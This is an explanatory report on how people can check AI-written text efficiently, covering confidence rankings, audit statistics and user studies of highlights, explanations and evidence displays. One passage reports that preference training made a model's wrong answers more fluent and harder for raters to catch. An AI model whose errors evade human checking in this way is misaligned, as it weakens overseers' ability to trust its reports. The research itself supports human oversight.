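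*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that average time per CT scan fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes with AI assistance. The radiologists could copy and edit the draft, so they may have saved the time on typing, looking at the scan or checking the text. The researchers say that diagnostic accuracy and safety still need separate evaluation.

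## Spending a limited number of checks

Researchers can estimate how much a ranking should help before testing it on people. They assume that the checker follows the order of the scores and recognises every error among the claims they look up. Real checkers may do worse because they miss errors, or better because they know something about the subject.

### What a ranking is worth

Five random checks of the Renholm biography, with 7 wrong claims among 25, find 1.4 errors on average. To estimate the same figure for ranked checks, suppose that the scores of wrong and correct claims follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines how far apart the curves are, in standard deviations:

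d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For an AUROC of 0.80, d is 1.41 × 0.84 = 1.19. With the curve for wrong claims centred on 0, the threshold t that leaves five claims below it satisfies

7 Φ(t) + 18 Φ(t − 1.19) = 5

The solution is t = −0.10. About 46% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones score below it, so the five checks find 7 × 0.46 = 3.2 errors and leave nearly four. This is only an illustration, since real scores are seldom bell-shaped and often bunch at a few values. In the Renholm table, the five lowest scores happened to include four errors.

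A checker working in random order would need 11 or 12 checks to find 3.2 errors, so the ranking saves six or seven checks. Correcting those errors would raise the biography from 72% to about 85% correct, compared with 78% after five random checks. The same calculation gives 2.2 errors for an AUROC of 0.65 and about 4 for 0.90. The best scorers in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.80.

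The benefit of checking claims in ranked order shrinks as the checker moves up the list. The first ten checks find about five errors, and the next claim then has about a 28% chance of being wrong, the same as a random claim had at the start.

Ranking also yields less when errors are rare. If only one of the 25 claims were wrong, five ranked checks would find it about 60% of the time, compared with 20% for random checks, but at least four of the five would go to correct claims. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for verifying citations, similarly concludes that checking with a language model is useful mainly where errors are common, or where people later filter out the false alarms.

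dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, tested ranked checking on real outputs. Four models labelled tweets about 16 disasters, for example as useful or not useful for humanitarian aid, and rated the probability that each label was right. Correcting the least confident 20% of labels gave higher accuracy than correcting a random 20% in every case except one model on one cyclone. Asking a model to pick the doubtful labels from a long list worked less well. It often returned the wrong number of items, and its choices changed when the researchers shuffled the list. The study used single labels instead of claims, and it simulated a checker who never made a mistake.

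### Harm, repair and time

The claim most likely to be wrong isn't always the best one to check. An error may be harmless, impossible to settle or slow to look up. A better rule is

priority = chance of error × harm × chance that a check catches the error / time

Suppose someone has to check a text about a medicine, with harm rated on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Claim | Chance of error | Harm | Chance of catching it | Minutes | Priority |
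|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum daily dose | 0.2 | 10 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Year of approval | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Why the maker dropped an earlier version | 0.7 | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |

Sorting by confidence alone would reverse this order. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, because giving the dose a 0.02 chance of error instead of 0.2 would rank it below the year of approval.

Doing checks in order of priority can still waste time when checks can't be split. Suppose the checker has ten minutes and three possible checks. One takes six minutes and prevents 7 units of harm on average, and the other two take five minutes each and prevent 5 units each. The six-minute check has the highest priority, but doing it first leaves too little time for another, so the checker prevents 7 units on average instead of the 10 that the two shorter checks would prevent together.

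Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a version of this rule on 720 answers about company accounts and scientific findings, half of which contained planted errors. With reviews limited to 144, ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full rule both selected almost only wrong answers. However, only about 43 of the answers chosen by risk alone had errors that the available evidence could directly correct, compared with about 102 of those chosen by the full rule.

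Despite the improvement, the rule left more error than ranking by risk when errors were weighted by severity. It prioritised wrong numbers, which are easy to fix, and left every exaggerated claim about the scope of a finding unreviewed. Park and colleagues set the weights for harm and ease of repair by hand, and raising the two factors behind the ease-of-repair weight by 0.2 removed the improvement. Fixed rules determined which errors counted as repairable, so the experiment doesn't show which errors a human reviewer would manage to fix.

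Harm is hard to estimate automatically, but a claim's importance to the question could substitute for it. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important. For questions with a single right answer, only about 4 of 22 claims were labelled vital. When the researchers replaced the key fact with a false one, the answer's FActScore fell by only about 5 to 7%, even though the answer had become useless. A claim can still be harmful without being important to the question, such as a dangerous dose mentioned in passing.

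Checkers can also decide how thoroughly to check. In *BudgetVerify*, Jenq and Shen (2026) had a small program choose between no check, a light check and a full check for each answer to a financial question. The light check looked for obvious slips, such as a miscopied number. The full check solved the problem again from the source and compared the answers. For all six models tested, accuracy rose quickly at first as the checking budget grew, then more slowly. Selective checking sometimes matched or beat a full check of every answer, possibly because full checks changed some answers that were already right. Language models did all the checking, so the gains could differ with human checkers.

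### Why some checks should go to unflagged claims

A checker who always starts with the lowest scores never learns how often the highest-scoring claims are wrong. In the Renholm biography, the highest-scoring claims include those about the prize and the death in Tromsø. *DECK* (2026) calls errors "entrenched" when a model makes them consistently and confidently.

Random checks of unflagged claims can expose such errors, though using some checks this way finds slightly fewer errors overall. In the illustration above, four ranked checks and one random check of the remaining claims would find about 2.9 errors, compared with 3.2 for five ranked checks.

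However, random checks are a poor way to find a rare error in a single text. Five of them miss a lone error among 25 claims 80% of the time (1 − 5/25), and a lone error among 100 claims 95% of the time (1 − 5/100). They are more useful for estimating how many errors the unflagged claims contain across many texts. If a share p of those claims is wrong, the chance that r random checks find no error is about (1 − p)^r. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p, with 95% confidence:

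p = 1 − 0.05^(1/r) ≈ 3/r for large r

Five random checks that find no errors show only that the error rate is probably below 45%. With 30 such checks the limit falls to about 10%, and with 300 to about 1%. Few people would make 300 random checks on one biography, but an organisation could make one on each of 300 biographies. The limit would then apply to the average error rate across the biographies, not to the error rate of any particular one.

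Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, warn that checking mostly low-confidence answers under-represents confident errors. They instead sort answers into confidence bands, check a random sample from each band and weight the results by the size of the band:

estimated accuracy = Σ (share of answers in the band) × (share of checked answers in the band that were correct)

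Confidence scores don't have to be calibrated to help estimate accuracy, because they only divide the answers into bands. In simulations with 8,000 multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 80.5%. Checking 200 answers, with more checks for larger bands, estimated this with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Giving every band the same number of checks raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in one band. A plain random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so using bands helped only a little.

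### Longer texts and the same number of checks

Suppose a checker looks up five random claims, finds nothing wrong and has to decide whether to publish the text. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, an October study, calculate how much trust such a clean result deserves. If the text has n claims, f of them wrong, the chance that b random checks miss every error is

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

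where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If the text had a probability p of being free of errors before the check, the probability after a clean check is

p / (p + (1 − p) q)

The table applies these formulas to texts that have an even chance of being free of errors and otherwise contain two.

| Claims in the text | Chance that five checks miss both errors | Chance that a text that passes has no errors | Checks needed to make that chance 80% |
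|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 |

With 80 claims, five clean checks hardly change the original 50%. The number of checks has to grow in proportion to the length of the text to keep the same level of trust. Adding true claims therefore makes a flawed text more likely to pass and a pass less informative. Trivial claims such as "California exists" have the same effect if the checker samples from a list that includes them.

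How much trust a text needs depends on the stakes. If publishing a flawed text does nine times as much harm as publishing a sound one does good, publishing is worthwhile only if the text is at least 90% likely to be free of errors. For 80 claims with two possible errors, reaching 90% takes 53 checks.

Texts with many errors are less of a problem. When a fifth of the claims in the flawed texts were wrong, a passing text's chance of being sound fell only from 82% at 10 claims to 76% at 80. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed their formulas by assembling artificial texts from labelled claims and simulating a perfect checker. This tests the arithmetic, but not how people check real texts, where errors may be linked and some claims may matter more than others.

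### Several small checks or one large one

A person could also check a long argument or calculation as a whole. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a September study, work out when several small checks are a better use of the same effort. Their calculation uses three probabilities:

- c, the chance that the person carries out a check correctly
- q, the chance that a false result passes a check that the person carries out correctly
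- a, the chance that the model supplies what the person needs for the check

In the worst case, a false result passes every check that the person gets wrong. If these probabilities are the same for each of n checks, then

chance of accepting a false result ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

chance of accepting a true result ≥ (ac)ⁿ

Adding checks lowers the chance that a false result passes, but also the chance that a true one does, because each check can reject a true result by mistake.

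In one example, a model has multiplied two 20 × 20 grids of numbers, and a person checking the result wants to accept at most 5% of false results and at least 90% of true ones. Redoing the multiplication would expose any error, but Zhang and colleagues assume that a person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so the person could accept up to 6.2% of false results. A shorter test multiplies the grids by a random list of zeros and ones, and exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. If the person performs each test correctly about 99% of the time, five tests accept at most 3.3% of false results and at least 91.1% of true ones. Only five tests guarantee both targets, because four could accept more than 5% of false results and six could reject more than 10% of true ones.

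The small checks have to be much easier than the large one for this to work. When the researchers halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it met both targets by itself. Each small check also needs a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the result, which checks of separate facts don't have. For a conference schedule with 100 requirements, one of which may be broken, a random check finds the broken one only 1% of the time. If the person carries out 90% of checks correctly, the schedule would have to pass 332 random checks to meet the 5% limit, so checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

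A biography is more like the schedule than the multiplication, because most of its claims are independent. The method may work better for derivations, if someone can find a test that is sensitive to a mistake in any step. The figures for human reliability are assumptions, and the study's experiments used only language models.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a checker who also wants to follow up suspicious claims should reserve a fixed share of checks for claims chosen at random. The statistical guarantee then relies only on the random checks, so it holds even if the suspicions are useless, but reaching the same level of confidence takes more checks.

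### Linked errors and faulty checks

The calculations so far treat errors as separate, but they often occur together in the same answer. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), only 12 of 40 answers to questions about a set of documents contained invented material, but those 12 usually contained several inventions each. The flawed answers from Google's Gemini averaged four.

A checker who finds one error should therefore raise the priority of nearby claims and of claims that depend on it. The claim that Renholm wrote a popular book has only a 0.07 chance of being wrong, but four other claims depend on it, so its priority is 5 × 0.07 = 0.35, the same as that of a separate claim with a 0.35 chance of error. Because errors cluster, a random audit of five claims from one biography also gives less information about biographies in general than an audit of one claim from each of five.

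Checks can also miss errors. If the checker recognises only 80% of the errors they check, five ranked checks find 2.6 errors instead of 3.2. When r random checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate rises from about 3/r to 3/(0.8r), because some of the claims that passed may be wrong. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes random audits of companies that run language models, gives an extreme example in which a test detects only 1% of the cheating. An auditor using it needs about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of catching a company that cheats on a tenth of requests.

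Automatic verifiers reduce the effort of checking but add false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 claims that a verifier had rejected. Only 284 of them, or 47%, contradicted the guidelines. The verifier was wrong about 235, another 50 were correct according to other sources, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. Changing every rejected claim would have introduced many new errors.

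People can use a verifier to estimate a model's accuracy if they measure the verifier's mistakes on a sample and correct for them. Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels this requires with the number needed to check the model's answers directly. Even under ideal assumptions, using a verifier required fewer human labels in only 6 of 56 model pairings on text questions, and in none of the 56 on questions with images. The verifiers often accepted wrong answers, so people had to label many examples to measure how often that happened.

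## Choosing what the checker sees

The estimates of a ranking's value assume that checkers follow it, and whether they do depends partly on how the scores appear on the screen. For example, the false claim that Ida Renholm led three expeditions to the Barents Sea has a score of 0.35. The designer of a checking tool must make at least five choices about this claim.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
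|---|---|---|
| How much to mark | Colour all 25 claims | Colour only the five below 0.5 |
| Form of the mark | A shade of red | The words "low confidence" or the number 0.35 |
| Doubtful text | Leave "three expeditions" in place | Delete it or write "several expeditions" |
| Timing | Show the scores at once | Show a score when the reader clicks on the claim |
| Support | Add nothing | Add a source or a model's explanation |

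Each way of showing confidence has a drawback. Colouring only five claims keeps the page readable, but it makes the other 20 look equally safe. The label "low confidence" is easy to understand, but it would also apply to the claim that she married a painter (0.45), so a reader with time for one check couldn't tell which claim to choose. Showing the numbers preserves the order of the claims but clutters the text.

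### Colouring every phrase

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of marking an answer in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. In the first, participants read an answer about the films Beyoncé had starred in, next to a source text they were told to treat as accurate. The researchers had written the answer so that about half of it was wrong. Participants rated the plain answer and then the six marked versions. The second experiment used a medical question and a human resources question.

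One design coloured everything on a scale from red to green, another coloured only the text that scored below a threshold, and a third added numbers. Each design had one version that scored phrases and another that scored single terms. The table gives average ratings out of 7 for trust in the AI system and for how easy it was to judge the answer's accuracy.

| Design | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second | Ease, first | Ease, second |
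|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| All phrases coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Phrases with numbers | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| All terms coloured | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 |
| Doubtful terms coloured | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 |
| Terms with numbers | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 |

Participants in the second experiment clearly preferred the design that coloured every phrase when they ranked all the designs together. The evidence that this design made judging easier is weaker, because its advantage over plain text was statistically significant only in the first experiment. Numbers on single terms made judging harder in the second experiment. Do and colleagues suspect there were too many marks, since the first answer had 10 scored terms and the later ones had 17 and 39.

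Most participants had already rated the plain answer as inaccurate, and their trust rose once the colours confirmed their doubts, even though half of the answer was wrong. Trust fell among the few who had thought the answer accurate (17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second). Some of these changes would probably have happened without the colours, because people who give an extreme first rating tend to give a more moderate one next.

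These ratings don't show that anyone caught an error. Participants saw the same answer seven times, and the researchers had planted its errors and made sure the scores reflected them. A real scorer would give some errors a green background, and a display that people find easy to use could cause them to miss those errors.

### Hiding doubtful text

In *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), 148 employees of one company imagined they were journalists and read four biographies by ChatGPT. The biographies came from the set that Min and colleagues had labelled by hand, and about 43% of their facts were wrong. After reading each biography, participants judged whether a statement from the original biography was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. Each participant saw one of five displays.

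| Display | Trust in the system (out of 5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened the Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong text highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Correct text highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong text removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong text made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Hiding the errors produced more trust than any other display and more correct judgments than highlighting them. People who saw the errors highlighted made the fewest correct judgments and used the Wikipedia page least, but neither result differed significantly from that for plain text.

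This doesn't mean that a checking tool should hide doubtful claims. People who read the edited biographies never saw the errors in them, so the experiment measured how well they avoided being misled, not how well they could find mistakes. The display also hid only wrong facts because it relied on human labels. A real scorer would hide many correct ones too, as Bouchard and colleagues' filter did. Do and Geyer say that their findings don't apply to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight. As a compromise, they suggest showing hidden text when the reader points at it, which would let a checker recover "three expeditions" and look it up.

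### Marks that lower trust

Highlighting had the opposite effect on trust in a larger experiment. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI search to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The nine questions covered subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some answers had only low-certainty text highlighted, in orange, and others also had high-certainty text highlighted in green. Both versions lowered trust and willingness to share the answer, and orange alone lowered them more.

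The two groups may have differed because the IBM employees had an accurate source beside the answer and could see that the colours were right. The people in the search experiment had no such text, so an orange passage may have made the whole answer look unreliable.

The highlights lowered trust without leading people to check more. People who saw them clicked on fewer results and spent less time on the page than people who saw the same answers without highlights. Links to references increased clicking, time spent and trust, but they raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented. Adding a link to each claim may therefore make false claims more convincing, unless readers open the links or the tool has confirmed that the sources support the claims.

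### What readers think confidence means

An October 2026 study, *When Should I Trust This?* by Warren, Eser and colleagues, combined eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151 more. The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so a person didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

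A short explanation beside the score might prevent some of this confusion. For example, "Of claims with this score, about 35 in 100 are correct" can be read only one way, but it is accurate only if the tool's scores are calibrated.

Each person in the experiment saw a screenshot of one answer, which was about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure medicine. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots had no indicator, and others had a confidence label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with a sentence about confidence.

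On a 1-to-5 scale, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. Ratings for answers marked as high and low confidence differed by about the same amount, at 3.77 and 3.62. Percentages received the lowest trust ratings of all the indicators, although most interviewees had said they preferred them. Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

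The experiment could not show whether a good indicator helps people catch errors. Warren and colleagues paired both high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the marks did not indicate which answers were correct. Participants also had nothing to click on and no decision to make. The survey suggests a further obstacle outside the laboratory. Although 79% of respondents thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, asking it for a confidence rating was among their least common ways of checking an answer.

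### Rejecting good answers along with bad ones

Warren and colleagues also cite *To Rely or Not to Rely?* by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) for the finding that highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. The paper's evidence that people rejected more correct answers is mixed.

In that experiment, 400 people answered two hard logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. One group saw words with a probability below about 0.37 in red and those between 0.37 and 0.61 in pink. Another group saw a standard reminder to verify the information. The table covers cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice.

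| Response to the advice | Plain advice | Highlighted words | Reminder to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed good advice | 66% | 52% | 71% |
| Logic: followed bad advice | 56% | 38% | 44% |
| Jars: fully adopted a good estimate | 47% | 30% | 39% |
| Jars: fully adopted a bad estimate | 32% | 23% | 21% |

On the logic questions, highlighting significantly reduced the use of bad advice, but the drop in the use of good advice could have been due to chance. On the jar task, people were significantly less likely to adopt a good estimate in full, but just as likely to move at least partway towards it. Overall, highlighting made people more cautious, but it is uncertain how much this kept them from benefiting from good advice.

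Whether that caution helps depends on how often the model is right. Taken at face value, the logic figures imply that if half of the advice is good, people would make the right choice about 55% of the time with plain advice and 57% with highlights. If 72% of the advice is good, matching the share of good claims in the Renholm biography, highlighting would lower the share of right choices from 60% to 55%, while the plain reminder would raise it to 67%. The reminder had no such advantage on the jars, however, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

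The highlights came from raw word probabilities, so better scores might have done less harm to good advice. Participants were also told not to consult other sources, so a red word could only make them more or less willing to accept the answer. A checker who can consult sources can look up a flagged claim instead of just trusting or rejecting it.

### Passages, explanations and full documents

A tool can save the checker some searching by showing evidence next to the claim. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence in an experiment with 162 people. Participants judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and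 a third saw a language model's explanation.

The published results give each group's accuracy and the share of answers it accepted, which together determine how many errors it caught. If a group accepts a share h of the correct answers and catches a share d of the wrong ones, then

accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − d)

Subtracting the second from the first gives d = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. The last two rows of the table come from this calculation.

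| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in how confident they felt. But people who read explanations missed more than half of the errors, and their accuracy looked decent only because most of the answers were correct. They also trusted the AI more than the other groups did.

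At these speeds, someone with ten minutes would catch about 4.4 errors with the paragraphs and about 2.9 with either the full article or the explanations. These figures are approximate because the times cover only answers that people judged correctly. The paragraphs may not be better for every kind of claim. For answers that summarised or listed several points, the group with the full article was the most accurate, though its lead over the group with the paragraphs was not statistically significant. A tool could show the paragraphs first and link to their place in the article.

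This experiment put the explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify whatever answer it received, but told participants that a different AI would say whether it thought the answer was correct. A model free to disagree might have misled fewer people.

### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

Three years earlier, Si, Goyal and colleagues had tested explanations from a model that was free to disagree (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023). They gave 80 people claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to verify. For each claim, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, read ten Wikipedia passages and explained whether the claim was true. It judged 78% of the claims correctly.

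The table divides the claims by whether the model's explanation reached the right verdict, including for the groups that never saw it.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

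People were about equally accurate overall with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), but they took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. When an explanation was wrong, however, people were less accurate than with no help. Showing the passages alongside the explanations did not solve this problem, even though people then took as long as they did with passages alone.

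Showing readers arguments for both sides reduced overreliance but also made correct verdicts less persuasive. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. The model's argument against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, while its argument for it repeated that he was third. A reader with no other source had to decide which of two fluent paragraphs to believe.

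Passages help only if the search finds the right ones. For about a fifth of the claims, the ten passages lacked some of the necessary evidence, and people who relied on them were much less accurate on those claims. A checking tool should therefore distinguish claims that its passages contradict from claims for which it found nothing useful.

### Whether a justification exposes an error

Models have improved greatly since 2023, but their justifications may not have become more useful to a checker. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of whether a justification lets readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They first divide answers into right and wrong, then divide each of those groups by whether a rater judged the answer correctly before seeing the justification. The score is the average accuracy across the four groups once raters have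 seen it:

v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Because right and wrong answers count equally, a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5 even if the model is right 90% of the time, whereas ordinary accuracy would be 0.9. A simpler version of the score averages only the last two rows of the table from Irons and colleagues. It is 0.82 for both the full article and the paragraphs, but 0.69 for the explanations.

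Zhu and colleagues tested justifications by having 19 undergraduates each judge eight answers to mathematics problems without the model's working and eight with it. They judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the working and 80.9% with it. The difference is about four judgments out of 152 in each condition, which is too small to show that the working did harm, but the results gave no sign that it helped.

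For larger tests, the researchers used language models as raters. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise. Preference training of an open model called Tulu 3.1 also made its errors in school arithmetic harder for raters to catch. Before the training, raters recognised 72% of the wrong answers they had first accepted without a justification once they read one. After the training, they recognised 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all of the model's answers more fluent, and so removed clues that some were wrong.

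Two methods that added information to a justification reliably helped. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to highlight any inconsistencies. For factual questions, the rewritten justification included the results of an external fact-check. Changing a justification's style or adding calibrated expressions of confidence did not reliably help.

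## Whether highlights help people find errors: experiments in search, coding and translation

Three experiments recorded whether people searched again after seeing highlights, what code they changed and which mistranslations they corrected. These actions are better evidence about checking than ratings of trust or ease. But the highlights marked words and numbers instead of whole claims, and all the AI systems are now old. Newer models make fewer and different errors, though people's reactions to a highlighted word may have changed less.

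| | Search | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | GPT-3, spring 2023 | Codex, June 2022 | NLLB 3.3B, study published in 2025 |
| People | 120 online workers | 30 programmers | 24 professional translators |
| Source of the highlights | Word probabilities | Word probabilities, or other programmers' edits | Model uncertainty, a trained error detector, or other translators' edits |
| How people could check | Ask the search tool again | Run tests on the code | Compare with the English text, look up terms |

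### Searching for the right car

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine running a delivery service and having to choose between two vehicles. The better one had more cargo space for its length.

A first experiment with 90 people showed why highlights might be needed. On four easy pairs of vehicles, people using a search tool based on GPT-3.5 chose correctly about as often as people using an ordinary search engine, and took half the time. On the fifth pair, the model tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of the tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users, and nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again.

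In the second experiment, which added colours, 120 participants each compared three pairs of vehicles using a tool based on GPT-3, an older model whose word probabilities researchers could still access. One group saw plain text, a second saw a measurement in red if its probability was 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements in green. For a number such as 47.2, only the probability of "47" counted.

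To control when the tool made mistakes, the researchers also put the correct measurements into the model's hidden instructions for every query except the first one about the third pair. The tool was therefore mostly right and confident about the first two pairs, but its first answer about the third was often wrong and marked in red. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), also reported how many queries people made.

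| Third pair of vehicles | Plain text | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right vehicle | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average number of queries | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Both kinds of highlighting significantly raised the share of correct choices. On the first two pairs, all three groups did well.

The follow-up queries show how this happened. Some people began by asking the tool to make the whole comparison. Of the 19 who did so with plain text, only 2 asked a useful follow-up question about the second pair, when the answer was right, and only 2 about the third, when it was wrong. Among people who saw colours, 5 of 24 did so for the second pair and 15 of 31 for the third. The highlights therefore increased checking mainly when the answer was wrong, though about half of the people who saw them still didn't ask a useful follow-up question in that case.

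This is the strongest result in favour of highlights, but the conditions were unusually favourable. A second query took little effort and almost always exposed the error, because by then the model had the correct measurements. Outside the experiment, someone who asks a model again may get the same wrong number. The design also made the errors coincide with low confidence, so it didn't test what people do when a wrong number is highlighted in green.

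Adding green highlights to red ones had no clear benefit. On the two easy pairs, people who saw both colours were significantly slower than people who saw plain text, while red alone caused no detectable delay.

### Correcting code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 employees of a large technology company three short programming tasks, each with a faulty solution written by OpenAI's Codex model. Participants had ten minutes to correct each solution and could run a set of tests at any time. Each person did one task without highlights, one with highlights on low-probability tokens, and one with highlights on tokens that other programmers had edited.

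To make the last kind, the researchers had six other programmers correct each solution, then highlighted every token that at least four of them had changed or removed. They set the probability threshold so that both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of code, 203 characters for edits and 205 for low probabilities.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had edited |
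|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (out of 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens brought no benefit. People were significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability highlights, but only marginally faster than with no highlights. The ten-minute limit probably hid part of the difference, since people who ran out of time would have needed longer.

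The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to detect a moderate improvement. If each result were a pass or a fail, the gap between 38% and 50% would be only about one standard error with 30 people.

The probability highlights often marked correct code, such as the words "class", "if" and "return" or the name of a new variable. As in prose, a low probability at these points may only have meant that the code could have continued in other good ways. One participant saw so many of these highlights that they seemed like noise, and ignored them all.

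The edit-based highlights, by contrast, showed almost exactly what needed fixing. One task was to convert a number to base 7, and Codex's solution added an unnecessary zero to the end of every result. The only highlight was on that zero, and deleting the zero made the code pass every test. In another task, the smallest change that made the code work was to correct the only two highlighted places. Checkers normally don't have such highlights, because output that six people had already corrected would not need checking again.

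The experiment therefore shows what highlights might achieve if a tool could predict people's corrections almost perfectly. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a tool on the edits that coding assistants already record. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) instead pairs faulty programs with minimal repairs to estimate which lines and tokens need changing. Unlike a tool trained on people's edits, this approach could highlight errors that people usually overlook.

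The base 7 solution also failed to handle an unusual input that the tests didn't cover. Even the near-perfect highlights missed this error, because they couldn't mark code that wasn't there. Three of the nine people who saw the highlighted zero submitted code with this fault, as did three of the ten with probability highlights and two of the eleven with no highlights. The highlights therefore didn't help people avoid this error, but they didn't clearly make things worse either.

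Some participants complained that a highlight didn't tell them what to change. *HiLDe* (2025) describes a coding assistant that deals with this by letting programmers open a highlighted token and read about alternatives. The assistant used Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Eighteen people each completed two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant. With HiLDe, their code had 31% fewer security vulnerabilities, and they considered each suggestion for an average of 76 seconds, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant.

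The highlights may account for only part of HiLDe's benefit. For code that stored passwords, HiLDe offered secure alternatives that the ordinary assistant never suggested, and every solution written with the ordinary assistant was insecure. But one participant's account suggests that the highlights also helped. The participant saw the function "scanf" highlighted, guessed that the model might have a safer option, opened the list and chose one.

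### Correcting translations

The translation experiment was closest to ordinary professional work. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 12 translators correct machine translations from English into Italian and another 12 correct translations into Dutch. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts, and the translations came from NLLB 3.3B, an open model from Meta. For each language, three translators worked with each of four displays:

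- **No highlights**
- **Model uncertainty:** the researchers ran NLLB ten times with random parts of the network switched off, then highlighted the words whose probabilities varied most.
- **Trained highlights:** XCOMET, a model trained on translation errors that people had marked, chose the words.
- **Human-derived highlights:** three other professionals had already edited the same translations. Words that two of them changed counted as minor errors, and words that all three changed counted as major ones.

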